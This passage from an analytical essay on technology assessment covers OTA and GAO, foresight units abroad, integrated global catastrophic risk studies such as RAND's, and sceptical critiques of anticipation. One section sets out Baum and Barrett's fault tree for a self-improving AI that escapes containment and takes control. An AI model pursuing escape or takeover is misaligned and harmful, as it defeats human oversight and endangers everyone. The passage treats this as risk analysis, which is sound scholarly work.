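The duplication argument looks weakest. Packard said that Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) could do the same work. But Congress had to fund a pilot project there in 2001, and GAO completed just 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. The office was slow, but that doesn't explain why it was closed when it was. Senators were already questioning its delays and usefulness in 1979, and *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written as the closure approached, finds that the office's critics were repeating objections made before it existed. The main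 change by 1995 was the majority in Congress, which wanted visible savings and included many members who distrusted the office.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office still exists on paper, without staff or money.

### What Congress uses now

GAO has since taken over much of the work. It set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports 32 technology assessments, 53 two-page explainers and more than 90 technical consultations in 2024 alone. The agency has also started publishing short papers on emerging technologies. The second, from April 2026, covers brain implants for human augmentation, general-purpose robots and ways to deal with orbital debris.

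However, GAO as a whole is shrinking. Orice Williams Brown (2026) told senators in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* that the agency's planned workforce for 2027 was 10.2% smaller than at the end of fiscal 2024. The National Taxpayers Union's *Cutting Congress's Watchdog Would Be a Costly Mistake* reports that a House bill for 2026 would have cut GAO's funding by almost half, though Congress eventually kept it level.

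Members of Congress also turn to the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies and outside fellowship schemes. Company briefings fill some of the remaining gap in their knowledge of AI, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

Two proposals from 2026 would rebuild some of what Congress lost. In July the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* proposed to write GAO's team into law, give it $13.4 million a year and require it to do horizon scanning. That funding is well under half of OTA's last full budget, adjusted for inflation. In October five House members introduced a bill to revive OTA itself under a new name. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, any member could ask the new office for technical help and get a reply within 14 days. The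 board would also have to balance the studies that each party requested, as far as practicable. These rules address the old complaints about delay, narrow access and bias. But the bill specifies no funding, as FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* notes, and earlier versions failed.

### Europe's parliaments and Singapore's ministries

OTA inspired technology assessment in European parliaments. Lord Kennet, who created a network of those parliaments' assessment offices, wrote that OTA's closure "left us aghast" (io9, *A Key Reason Why U.S. Politicians Don't Understand Science*).

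Some European work pays more attention to public values. In 2021 the European Parliament's assessment unit consulted on gene-edited crops while members were considering whether to change the rules. It first mapped people's hopes and fears from seven perspectives, including ethical, economic and demographic ones, and used the map to choose which groups to consult. OTA also consulted interested groups, but Richard Sclove argued in a report for the Wilson Center that its seemingly objective studies obscured the value judgements behind them. Denmark's consensus conferences, the model for the Arizona group's forum, go further in involving the public. In Finland, politicians on the parliamentary Committee for the Future use foresight methods to evaluate proposals themselves.

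The two settings also differ in what legislators need. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that civil servants do more to develop policy under parliamentary systems, whereas Congress has to write the laws itself. A European office can be useful by helping members question a ministry's draft, but Congress often needs help writing its own.

Singapore has built anticipation into its executive. Its Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme studies methods of looking ahead and applies them across government. Fuerth lists it as one of only a handful of groups in the world that take this approach. It may suit his purposes better than an office attached to a legislature, because the people who scan and the people who decide work for the same government. But it is less independent, since an executive unit has no board with opposition members to protect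 it or ask what became of its warnings. Fuerth's brief description does not identify a decision that the programme changed, so it is better evidence that such a system can exist than that it works.

### Reports that nobody has to act on

Critics say that such units write reports that have no effect. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser passed on complaints from colleagues that most OTA studies gathered dust in a warehouse. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, published after the OTA closed, acknowledges that its reports only "occasionally" had a clear and identifiable impact.

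The best counterexample is the polygraph, or lie detector. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs more widely to investigate leaks of classified information. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that the machines could register stress but could not reliably show whether lying had caused it. Congress temporarily stopped the expansion. A few years later it drew on the same findings when it considered the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which limited private employers' use of the machines.

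Other evidence of uptake is weaker. In a 1990 survey, half of congressional staff called OTA very useful and none called it useless, but staff can find a report useful without changing a law because of it. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) reports that GAO's team compiled more than 70 policy options when Congress was debating the CHIPS Act, a law to support American semiconductor manufacturing. Members evidently wanted the help, but we cannot tell from this which options they would have missed without it. Williams Brown lists many legal provisions that followed GAO's findings, on matters from Medicaid to payments to dead people, but does not credit any of them to a technology assessment.

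Defenders of these units reply that advice isn't supposed to bind anyone. Elected politicians make the decisions, and advisers gain influence by being trusted and giving advice in time. The polygraph study fits this account well. Congress had a decision to make, asked a fairly narrow question and got an answer from a source outside the administration.

However, polygraphs were decades old by then, so the study was hardly anticipatory. Rodemeyer and colleagues explain why agencies tend to favour this sort of work over foresight. OTA's founders had wanted it to give early warning, but it largely abandoned long-range foresight after members of Congress criticised it. Some saw little practical use in such studies, while many conservatives suspected that forecasts would lead to regulation. An office that depends on politicians for its budget will also hesitate to raise topics that embarrass them.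 GAO, too, is drawn towards current business, since requests and mandates from Congress take up at least 95% of its resources.

Even timely advice is of little use if no one reads it. A 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, found that the number of congressional committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. It recommended expanding GAO's capacity to produce scientific advice and creating an office to help Congress absorb it. Fuerth's feedback system would instead make officials check whether a policy was working, though it would not force a president to accept a forecast.

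### Reviewing knowledge and producing it

Foresight units mostly collect what other people already know. The OECD describes horizon scanning as mainly desk research, with expert consultations and workshops to improve the results. OTA analysed existing evidence, and by law could not set up a laboratory to test a doubtful claim. It could identify where more research was needed, but left that research to others. The two American proposals from 2026 follow the same model, with analysis, briefings and scanning.

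This kind of work can be very valuable. A few months of competent reading might have been enough to warn the officials who approved MTBE. It would have helped much less with mad cow disease, because in 1987 an assessor would have found no research on transmission to calves. An honest assessor would have reported that gap, and another organisation would then have had to pay for the research.

The units also tend to examine technologies separately. Williams Brown lists 44 completed or ongoing GAO assessments since 2019, and nearly every title names a single technology or problem, such as fusion energy or air quality sensors. Sclove's Wilson Center report similarly criticised OTA for missing the social effects that arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact, and for not explaining how one technology can set off a chain of further developments.

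The OECD is testing a way to assess synthetic biology, AI and robotics together. The issues it has identified so far include workforce skills, research security and clashes between governance cultures. These are reasonable concerns for a ministry, but addressing them would not require anyone to investigate how an advance in one of the three fields might make another more dangerous.

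## View three: a dedicated science of risk across technologies

Supporters of the third view would fund research on that kind of link. They also think people who study one technology at a time have no good way to decide which danger deserves the next million dollars. Many of them work on global catastrophic risk, the risk of serious harm worldwide, and want to study nuclear war, engineered viruses, advanced AI and volcanic eruptions as one subject.

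### The case for studying risks together

In *Seven Reasons For Integrated Emerging Technologies Governance*, Baum (2013) argues mainly that governing emerging technologies together would save effort. Baum, who co-founded a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had been to a conference where each talk covered one technology but most of the ideas applied to all of them. One forecasting team could serve every technology, since they all come out of research and development. One group of specialists could learn to judge inventions that can both help and harm, such as synthesis methods that can make either vaccines or pathogens. Because these risks start with a fairly small number of researchers, a single body could also learn how to work with laboratories, set one standard for what they disclose and protect their whistleblowers. It would have to win over legislators only once,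 and could use the same approach to build relationships with industry, universities and campaigners.

Baum wants a single system of governance, so not all seven reasons apply to research. The ones about shared forecasting and methods do, but whistleblowing rules are a matter for regulators. The argument also depends on skills transferring between technologies. Someone who forecasts gene synthesis well may be poor at forecasting AI, and there is no evidence either way in Baum's short essay.

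Trade-offs between risks provide a stronger reason for such a science. For example, spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere might cool the planet, but it could also disturb the climate in unexpected ways. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) describes how such a scheme could add a second disaster to the first. If a nuclear war or a large eruption stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had been masking would arrive quickly. This is a cascading risk, in which one failure sets off others in connected systems. A climate scientist can't judge it without some idea of how likely a war is.

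A single measure can also reduce several risks. Nuclear war, an asteroid strike and a huge eruption would all fill the sky with material that blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, so stored food would help after any of them. Counting these shared benefits can change which measure is the best use of scarce money. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) compares a $7.5 billion programme to track and deflect asteroids with a year's supply of very cheap food for everyone on Earth, costing $1.8 trillion. When asteroids and comets are the only hazards in the calculation, the asteroid programme reduces about twenty times as much risk per dollar as the food. When nuclear war is added, the food reduces about two and a half times as much risk per dollar as the asteroid programme.

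The inputs are rough, as Barrett stresses, and the result depends heavily on the yearly chance of a nuclear catastrophe, which ranges from zero to one in a thousand in the model. But asteroid specialists working alone would have had no reason to notice that the ranking could change.

The case for doing this work before something goes wrong needs a further argument. Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable assumes that a society survives its mistakes. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter written for the British government's chief scientific adviser, points out that people cannot learn by trial and error about a catastrophe that ends humanity.

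They also argue that we can infer more about natural dangers than about technological ones from our survival so far. Humans have lived for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 500 per century, our chance of lasting this long would have been less than 2%, so the natural risk is probably lower than 1 in 500. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century, and engineered pathogens for even less time, so we have no comparable record for either.

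Beckstead and Ord expect both markets and governments to do too little to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. Everyone benefits when that risk falls, so each country is tempted to leave the expense to others. Regulation imposes costs on a few industries, while its benefits are spread thinly and are mostly invisible. Many of the people who would benefit have not been born. These are good arguments for public money, but they do not show that a single field should receive it. The chapter itself discusses engineered pathogens and AI in turn.

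### How to make an integrated assessment

Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, reduce the task to asking what the risks are, how big they are, which actions would reduce them, and by how much. The most useful worked example is *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), by the American research institute RAND. Congress had called for an assessment in a 2022 law, and the Department of Homeland Security and the federal emergency agency, FEMA, asked a research centre run by RAND to do it.

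The work starts with choosing which hazards to cover. In the RAND study, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) covered six: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The law mentions emerging technologies in general, but they covered only AI and synthetic biology, and included synthetic biology under pandemics. Other lists are longer, such as the one in *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) from UNDRR, the UN's disaster risk office, which includes antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms.

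Setting the scope also means deciding what counts as harm. Willis and colleagues used four categories: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They reasoned that an event could kill relatively few people and still be a catastrophe if it brought civil society to a halt.

Researchers then trace the pathway from each hazard to the harm. One way is to draw a fault tree, which sets out everything that has to go wrong. Baum and Barrett describe one for an AI that becomes far more intelligent than people and takes control. Six conditions must all hold:

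1. Such an AI is physically possible.
2. Someone builds an early version that starts to improve itself.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Its designers fail to give it safe goals.
5. It does not adopt safe goals by itself.
6. Nobody, and no other AI, deters it.

Preventing any one of these conditions would prevent the catastrophe, so the tree shows where people could intervene. It also shows how sensitive the final figure is to the estimate at each step. If each of the six conditions had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the overall probability would be about 1.6%. If each had an 80% chance, it would be about 26%. Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much at every step.

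The damage a hazard does depends on who is in its way (exposure) and how badly it would hurt them (vulnerability). A severe solar storm would have done little to a society without electricity, but today it could black out whole regions for a long time because high-voltage transformers are slow to make. Cremer and Kemp give the similar example of a moderate eruption, which could be catastrophic if it struck near critical infrastructure. They add a fourth component of risk, the danger created by the response itself.

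Interactions between hazards are the hardest part. Barrett's basic formula treats hazards as independent. If two hazards each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, and the chance of both is 1%. If the first hazard's occurrence raises the chance of the second to 50%, the chance of at least one is still 19%, but the chance of both rises to 5%. An analyst who reports only the chance of at least one would miss this change, even though a society might well not survive two catastrophes at once. Barrett suggests adding branches to the fault tree for such combinations, but expects that many will remain unmodelled.

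Where data are missing, assessors often turn to expert judgement, which has its own problems. In a 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, only 29 replied, and the median respondent gave an 8% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity. Three years earlier, a panel of about 20 leading AI researchers had been sceptical of such outcomes. Beckstead and Ord, who describe both exercises, note that knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert in forecasting its effects on society.

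Willis and colleagues chose to review published research rather than survey experts. They still had to use judgement, for example when placing each hazard on a chart by the quality of the evidence and the geographic reach of the harm.

Assessors also have to separate uncertainty that research could reduce from uncertainty it could not. Astronomers can learn more about the risk of an impact by looking for more asteroids, but nobody can measure the true probability of a nuclear war. Willis and colleagues call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. This is roughly the reverse of normal usage and may confuse anyone who compares their study with others.

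The last step is to list the options. The RAND team used a scheme by the American risk scholar M. Granger Morgan, which groups options by where they interrupt the pathway. For solar storms, a society could in theory use less electricity, though doing so is expensive. It could also harden the grid, shut it down when a warning comes, keep spare transformers, or store food and plan repairs. If the assessors have estimated costs and effects, they can choose the combination that removes the most risk within a fixed budget.

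All this is only part of risk governance, which covers the institutions and procedures by which people identify, assess, manage and discuss risks. Willis and colleagues place their RAND study within a framework from the International Risk Governance Council. In this framework, people define the problem, study the risk and the concerns about it, judge whether the risk is tolerable, and then manage it, consulting those affected throughout. The study deals mainly with the first two stages.

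The council also distinguishes between complexity (causes are hard to trace), uncertainty (data are poor) and ambiguity (people see the risk differently). These distinctions help in comparing hazards because each problem needs different work. For example, more measurements will not settle a dispute about what people value.

### What RAND found

Willis and colleagues conclude that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade, mostly because of what people do.

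| Hazard | Likelihood | Next decade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Steady or falling | Clear on regional effects, limited on global ones |
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | About once in 10 million years | Steady or falling | Geological record and observations of the sky |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Rising | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
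| Climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Rising | Good on near-term temperatures, weaker on tipping points |
| Pandemic | No single figure | Rising | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered germs |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The AI row has probably aged the most, because the team's literature search ended in September 2023.

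Several likelihoods in the table are deliberately vague. Willis and colleagues focused on describing how each catastrophe might unfold rather than on estimating probabilities, because the evidence for many of the probabilities is very thin and the six hazards arise in such different ways that a single scale would obscure important differences between them. They asked the same questions about each hazard, so a planner can see which steps toward a catastrophe people understand and where someone could intervene.

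Leaving out probabilities is honest, but without them nobody can make Barrett's comparison between food and asteroid tracking, which was one of the main reasons to study the hazards together. Baum and Barrett offer a partial solution. If a measure helps against several hazards, it matters less which of them is biggest.

Comparing the hazards does help with planning. For hazards with good evidence and regional effects, such as small asteroids, Willis and colleagues recommend adapting the emergency plans that governments already have. For pandemics and other well-understood global hazards, they want international plans. For poorly understood hazards, including AI and engineered pandemics, they recommend strategies that work in many scenarios.

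The study is weaker on the links between hazards. The team names interactions among hazards as one of four factors driving overall risk, but the six assessments concentrate on direct effects. Each assessment also had its own small group of authors (two people for AI, one for asteroids), who reviewed existing research and did not conduct their own. The team recommends that the federal government fund a larger, coordinated research programme across disciplines, which is close to what supporters of this third view want.

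### What risk research is worth

A simple calculation shows when such a programme would be worth its cost. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 100 and has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 8,000. Its expected value is 100 − 0.01 × 8,000 = 20, so a government that knows nothing more should allow it.

Now suppose that research always reveals the danger in time, if there is one. The government stops the technology in the 1% of cases where it is dangerous and gains 100 in the other 99%, for an expected value of 99. The research is therefore worth 79, before subtracting what it costs. Real research does less well:

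| Research | Expected value of the technology | Worth of the research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | – |
| Always catches the danger | 99 | 79 |
| Catches it half the time | 59.5 | 39.5 |
| Catches it half the time, with 30% false alarms, all obeyed | 29.8 | 9.8 |
| Any quality, but nobody can act on it | 20 | 0 |

False alarms lose a lot of benefit because the technology is nearly always harmless. It is safe in 99% of cases, and in 30% of those a false alarm forfeits its benefit of 100, an average loss of 29.7 across all cases. Only about one alarm in sixty would be genuine, but the government should still obey every alarm because the possible loss is eighty times the benefit. But if the false alarm rate rose above about 40%, obeying every alarm would be worse than having no research.

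If officials responded less drastically to an alarm, with a second study that cleared the harmless technologies after a delay costing 10 and still stopped the dangerous ones, the research would be worth about 36.5 instead of 9.8. Researchers who raise false alarms fairly often can therefore still be useful, as long as officials have options between ignoring a warning and banning the technology.

The result also depends on how likely the danger was to begin with. If the chance were 0.1% instead of 1%, acting on the same error-prone research would lose 26 on average. A sensible government would ignore the alarms, and the research would be worth nothing. This is awkward for the whole approach, since Willis and colleagues thought they could not estimate this probability for AI.

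Barrett has developed a more careful version for global catastrophes, which measures the reduction in risk per dollar and so avoids putting a price on billions of lives. In the example with food and asteroids, perfect information would be worth up to $400 million if the analyst considers only asteroids and comets, and up to $2 billion if nuclear war is included. Research is more valuable when it might change a larger decision, and a study of several hazards at once is more likely to do that. However, Barrett calls the example highly idealised, and the figures are upper limits because no real study removes all uncertainty.

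### Contested values and few funders

Somebody had to decide that the loss in the calculation above was 8,000. Cremer and Kemp argue that researchers in this field make such decisions using values that most people do not share. Both worked in the field, at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they trace to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It combines the hope that humans will develop into something better, the belief that the best world is the one with the most total well-being, and the claim that effects on the far future can outweigh effects on people alive now. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could end intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently destroy its potential, which he understood partly as reaching the highest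 feasible level of technology. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major new inventions would count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would agree, though they acknowledge that little research has tested this.

These values can dominate the calculation. Bostrom considered a 1% chance that 10<sup>54</sup> people will live in the future, and concluded that even a minute reduction in the risk of losing them is worth more than saving a billion lives today. If the loss were that large instead of 8,000, almost any research would be worth its cost, and society should act on any alarm, however unreliable. Baum and Barrett accept much of this reasoning, and say that the value of reducing the risk may even be infinite. They avoid the problem by comparing only how much each measure lowers the probability of catastrophe, but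 they admit that this treats all catastrophes as equally bad.

The money also comes from few sources. Cremer and Kemp report that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on AI risks and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz founded the foundation. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise describes institutes that depend on a few technology fortunes.

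Cremer wrote in a forum post, also called *Democratising Risk*, that the two authors lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over the paper. One dispute was about whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. They still published it, and the post does not prove that any funder punished them. But the third test of a credible programme requires rival groups that can safely contradict each other, which is difficult when they all apply to the same few donors.

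One reply is that researchers can do this work without holding these values. The RAND study used definitions from an act of Congress and was funded by a government department. It discusses the objections to utilitarianism, and its four categories of harm are designed to suit people with different ethical views. Cremer and Kemp themselves accept that people with very different values can agree that extinction would be bad, and they recommend separating the study of catastrophes from the debate about which future is best. I expect most governments would find that separation easy, since they already protect people from floods and epidemics without a theory of the far future.

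Another reply is that the field has changed. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, divide the field's history into three waves and describe only the first as built on an explicitly techno-utopian worldview. Some defenders add that a small field with unusual values does no harm when other outlooks dominate the rest of research and policy. That is a fair defence of the field's existence, but it is less convincing when the field's members advise governments on which dangers to put first.

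More public funding would reduce the dependence on a few donors, although ministries that promote a technology have their own conflict of interest.

Cremer and Kemp's criticisms of the field's methods support integration. They object that researchers usually pick a few hazards, study each separately and ask whether it could kill everyone. They would rather ask how much an event adds to the overall danger, given how exposed and vulnerable people are, how they might respond and what else might fail as a result.

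## View four: doubts about looking ahead

The first three views all assume that studying a technology early helps society manage it. Alfred Nordmann, a German philosopher of technology, doubts that anyone can know much about the world a new technology will create. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that people usually find dangers more efficiently by trying things out. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, argued that nobody can steer science, however good the forecast. These arguments have different consequences for risk research, and a person can accept any one of them without the others.

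### Knowledge

Nordmann does not object to preparedness. Firefighters practise for an airliner hitting a nuclear power plant, and learner drivers expect a child to follow a ball into the road. Nordmann points out that these people are studying the present, because everything in their scenarios already exists and similar accidents have happened before. Forecasts of rising sea levels also concern the known world, since they extend a trend that scientists can already measure.

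A mind-reading machine would need breakthroughs that nobody has made, and by the time it was in ordinary use, people would have adjusted to it and might think differently about privacy. To judge its effects, an assessor would have to know how society had changed by then. Nordmann thinks nobody can know this, so adding caveats to a scenario doesn't solve the problem. Judging future people's technology by our values would also be paternalistic.

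In an earlier paper, *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) described how speculation comes to look real. In one example, an ethicist begins by saying that if direct links between brains and machines become possible, they could threaten privacy, and by the end of the sentence is treating that possibility as a problem that needs attention now. Another example starts from the idea that molecular manufacturing might arrive within 20 to 50 years and concludes that we must reorganise the economy for global abundance.

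Arguments about speculative futures take attention from other issues. *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about Nordmann's critique, quotes his warning that ethical concern "is a scarce resource and must not be squandered on incredible futures". The technology assessment scholar Armin Grunwald cites a similar complaint that Nordmann and Arie Rip made in 2009, that ethicists were discussing thought-reading devices while neglecting smaller developments that mattered more.

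Nordmann's main example of this neglect is fracking. He argues that the idea was old but surprised energy assessors because they expected the newest science to determine the future energy supply. He may be right, but he gives no evidence that they would have noticed fracking if they had spent less time on scenarios.

He would rather have assessors examine existing plans and grant proposals, ask whether anyone wants what the promoters are promising, and study how earlier technologies turned out. Wilsdon, in *From foresight to hindsight*, agrees that history is valuable and asks what skills and institutions governments would need to use it.

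One difficulty is that imagined technologies become real. In 2014 Nordmann listed brain-machine interfaces and solar-powered aeroplanes among those that existed only as hopes and promises. GAO now briefs Congress on brain implants, so anyone who had refused to consider them would have had to catch up. However, a solar-powered aeroplane flew round the world in 2016 and changed very little, which rather supports his view that visions of a technology are a poor guide to its effects.

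### Plausible futures as a way to question the present

Urueña (2022) gives the fullest reply to Nordmann in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, and thinks Nordmann's idea of anticipation is too narrow. Nordmann's criticisms are that pictures of the future make speculation look real, distract people from the present, and create an illusion of control. Urueña distinguishes four ways of using such pictures and asks how far the criticisms apply to each.

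| Use | What people do with the picture | How far the criticisms apply |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Treat it as a forecast and prepare for it | Fully |
| Strategic | Make it a target to reach or avoid, and plan the steps | Partly, because planners must fix a target and may ignore whatever does not bear on it |
| Exploratory | Compare several plausible futures to see what choices are open now | Less, provided that the group keeps several futures in play |
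| Critical | Ask who produced an existing vision, what it assumes and whose interests it serves | Hardly at all |

Supporters of anticipatory governance reject the predictive use and favour the exploratory and critical ones. Urueña therefore reads Nordmann's criticisms as advice on how to anticipate better.

This answers only part of the critique. Nordmann explicitly criticizes claims about what is merely plausible, as well as forecasts. He also supports the critical use, although he does not call it anticipation, as Urueña acknowledges. The main disagreement is therefore about the exploratory scenarios.

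Cynthia Selin, who worked on scenarios of this kind at the Arizona centre, explains in *Negotiating Plausibility* how the team checked its fictional scenes. Scientists said whether each device was possible within current understanding and listed the research it would need. The team also searched about 4,700 publications to see whether related work was already under way.

The checks did catch errors. One scene described a tattoo that its owner could redesign by moving magnetic ink under the skin. An engineer showed that a magnet strong enough to move the ink would pull it out, and the team dropped the scene. In another scene, the team replaced a single brain chip with a network of chips because nobody knew where in the brain memory works.

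But the test was lenient. When scientists objected that nobody was doing the work in question, the facilitator asked whether the device would function if researchers overcame one technical hurdle, which is close to the "if and then" reasoning that Nordmann criticises. The vetting could rule out a device that broke the laws of physics, but it couldn't show whether anyone would build the others or how people would use them.

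Selin and Urueña would reply that the scenes do not have to come true to be useful. People who disagree about whether a future is plausible have to explain why, which exposes their assumptions about the present. For example, a group that asks which kinds of nanotechnology would make cities sustainable has already assumed that the answer is a technology. Urueña admits that the lack of an agreed standard for settling such disagreements is a weakness, and that any standard will exclude some people's ideas.

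They also have a good reason to discuss the future, because other people already act on claims about it. Grunwald observes that when a government builds schools and trains teachers because of a forecast, it has spent the money even if the forecast proves wrong. Promoters of a technology also use visions of its future to attract grants. Nordmann agrees that somebody should challenge those visions, but he would treat them as proposals instead of possible futures.

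Many anticipatory exercises fall short of what their defenders want. Urueña's later review, *Enacting anticipatory heuristics* (2023), looked at 17 and found that most explored a technology's possible effects, while only five explicitly questioned its purposes. Two of those five had first projected the technology's merits and drawbacks, so participants discussed how to promote it rather than whether they wanted it. The sample was small and not presented as complete, but Urueña defends anticipation and had no obvious reason to be harsh. Selin also concedes that talk of the future can draw attention away from present problems, and that toxicity, fairness and access often make more sense as questions about today.

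### Learning by trial and error

Wildavsky's argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988) holds whether or not scenarios are coherent. He starts with the example of jogging. People are more likely to have a heart attack while running, but regular runners have fewer heart attacks overall. A government that banned running until somebody proved it safe would prevent a few visible deaths and cause more that nobody would trace to the ban. Wildavsky thought the same was true of many new technologies. They bring their own dangers, but they often replace something worse, and the wealth they create pays for better hospitals and stronger buildings.

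He also thought trial and error produces better information. Before a product is released, researchers have to guess which of its many possible dangers are worth studying, and most guesses will be wrong. Once people use the product, they discover the real dangers. A society can therefore spend less on guessing and more on resilience, the general ability to recover from harm. Skilled doctors and spare money help against dangers nobody has imagined, which no targeted study can do.

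Later writers turned this into a policy rule called "permissionless innovation". In a 2014 book of that title, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to make a strong case that serious harm will follow. His favourite example is the internet, where American officials in the 1990s mostly let companies try things and dealt with problems as they appeared.

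This works well when mistakes are small, show up quickly and can be corrected. When harm takes longer to appear, more people may be exposed before anyone notices. Suppose 1,000 people start using a product and the number of users doubles every year. If the product makes people ill after one year, about 2,000 people are using it when the first cases appear. If the illness takes ten years to develop, more than a million are using it by then. The longer delay alone makes the number of people exposed about 500 times as large.

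The damage from CFCs was delayed, and nobody could quickly undo it. Molina and Rowland used theory to predict ozone loss eleven years before scientists confirmed the ozone hole.

Trial and error also works only if somebody notices the error. Some British cows passed BSE to their calves, but officials could not learn this from experience while nobody was checking for it. And, as Beckstead and Ord pointed out, trial and error fails if the first mistake ends humanity.

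Selin adds that a society that waits can get stuck with an inferior technology once it becomes entrenched. Reacting afterwards is not always easy either. *Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Sarewitz, 2011) says that litigation and scientific uncertainty have bogged down the American system for regulating chemicals. Sarewitz also complains that drug regulators approve useful drugs too slowly and miss harmful ones. But regulators test drugs before they go on sale, so that example could equally support Wildavsky.

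Defenders of trial and error accept some of these exceptions. Wildavsky favoured anticipation when people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. Thierer allows restrictions in advance when the likely harm is catastrophic or irreversible. But somebody has to find out beforehand which technologies belong in this category. That requires early research into questions such as whether a gas breaks down within weeks or stays in the air for decades, and whether an engineered organism can spread by itself. Some of these questions are fairly cheap to answer.

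Trial and error cannot fully replace early research, because a society needs some early research to know which mistakes it can recover from. Wildavsky is more persuasive in arguing for less of it. Research that raises many false alarms can easily do more harm than good, and most new products do not pose a threat as serious as ozone depletion.

### Control

Even a reliable warning would be of limited use if nobody could change where research was going. Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compares scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. They finish fastest if they all work in sight of one another and watch for the next step that each new piece makes possible. A supervisor who directed every move would limit the group to what one person could work out. Scientists also do not know what the finished picture looks like, so nobody could write a sensible plan.

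Polanyi thought the uses of science were even harder to foresee. In January 1945 a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. He concluded, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." The Soviet Union, for instance, had stopped genetics for 25 years.

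Polanyi had also seen a gentler attempt to guide science. In 1945 the committee that distributed money to British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. The chemists wanted a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody ever mentioned this to him at Manchester, where he was a professor of chemistry. The episode shows that a polite list of suggestions achieved nothing, but it does not show that nobody can shape science.

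The atomic bomb supports only half of Polanyi's argument. Einstein could not have foreseen it, but after scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, governments set out to build a weapon and had one within seven years. Polanyi allows for emergencies in which scientists willingly work on public tasks. He also sets aside industrial and government laboratories, which develop much new technology, so his argument applies mainly to academic science.

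Sarewitz offers a larger counterexample. After the Second World War, the US government chose strategically which areas of science to advance, and the Department of Defense funded and bought new technologies. Over several decades, these choices led to revolutions in computing, materials science and molecular biology. Nobody planned the individual discoveries, so a government can apparently influence which fields grow without knowing what researchers will discover.

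Sarewitz still rejects the idea of control and says that most attempts to guide decisions by predicting technological paths have failed, some absurdly. He wants more people to be involved in decisions about research, and the values behind those decisions to be explicit. Márta Fehér likewise criticises Polanyi for exempting science from democratic control. Society already limits how scientists work. In the United States, for example, thousands of review boards decide whether research on human subjects can begin. But these boards protect participants and do not decide where a field should go.

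Polanyi's system also has a weakness when it comes to risk. He says that scientists judge work by its plausibility, originality and scientific value, which includes accuracy, theoretical importance and interest. A routine test of whether a petrol additive stays in groundwater would score badly on most of these, however useful it was to the public. Experts can also misjudge plausibility, as the panel did when it rejected Lovelock's plan to measure CFCs. Polanyi accepts such mistakes as necessary to keep out cranks. But Lovelock sailed anyway, and Polanyi wanted to protect that kind of independence.

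### What the doubts mean for risk research

Nordmann's argument counts against scenarios about mind-reading machines, and against ethical debates that treat those scenarios as likely. It does not count against a laboratory study of whether an existing nanoparticle damages lungs, or a programme that measures gases in the atmosphere. Nor does it count against Molina and Rowland's warning, because they applied known chemistry to gases that factories were already producing. Nordmann recommends tracking the consequences of decisions and learning from real-world experiments.

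Some of the third view's work is more open to these doubts. Engineers can base a reactor's fault tree on records of its pumps and valves, but Baum and Barrett's fault tree for an AI that takes control is a chain of conditions, most of which nobody had observed when they drew it in 2018.

Wildavsky's argument is a reason not to require every inventor to prove that a product is safe, and not to spend heavily on long lists of imagined hazards. It does not justify closing toxicology laboratories, because a laboratory test is itself a trial, on a scale where mistakes do little harm. Field monitoring is how a society discovers the mistakes it has already made.

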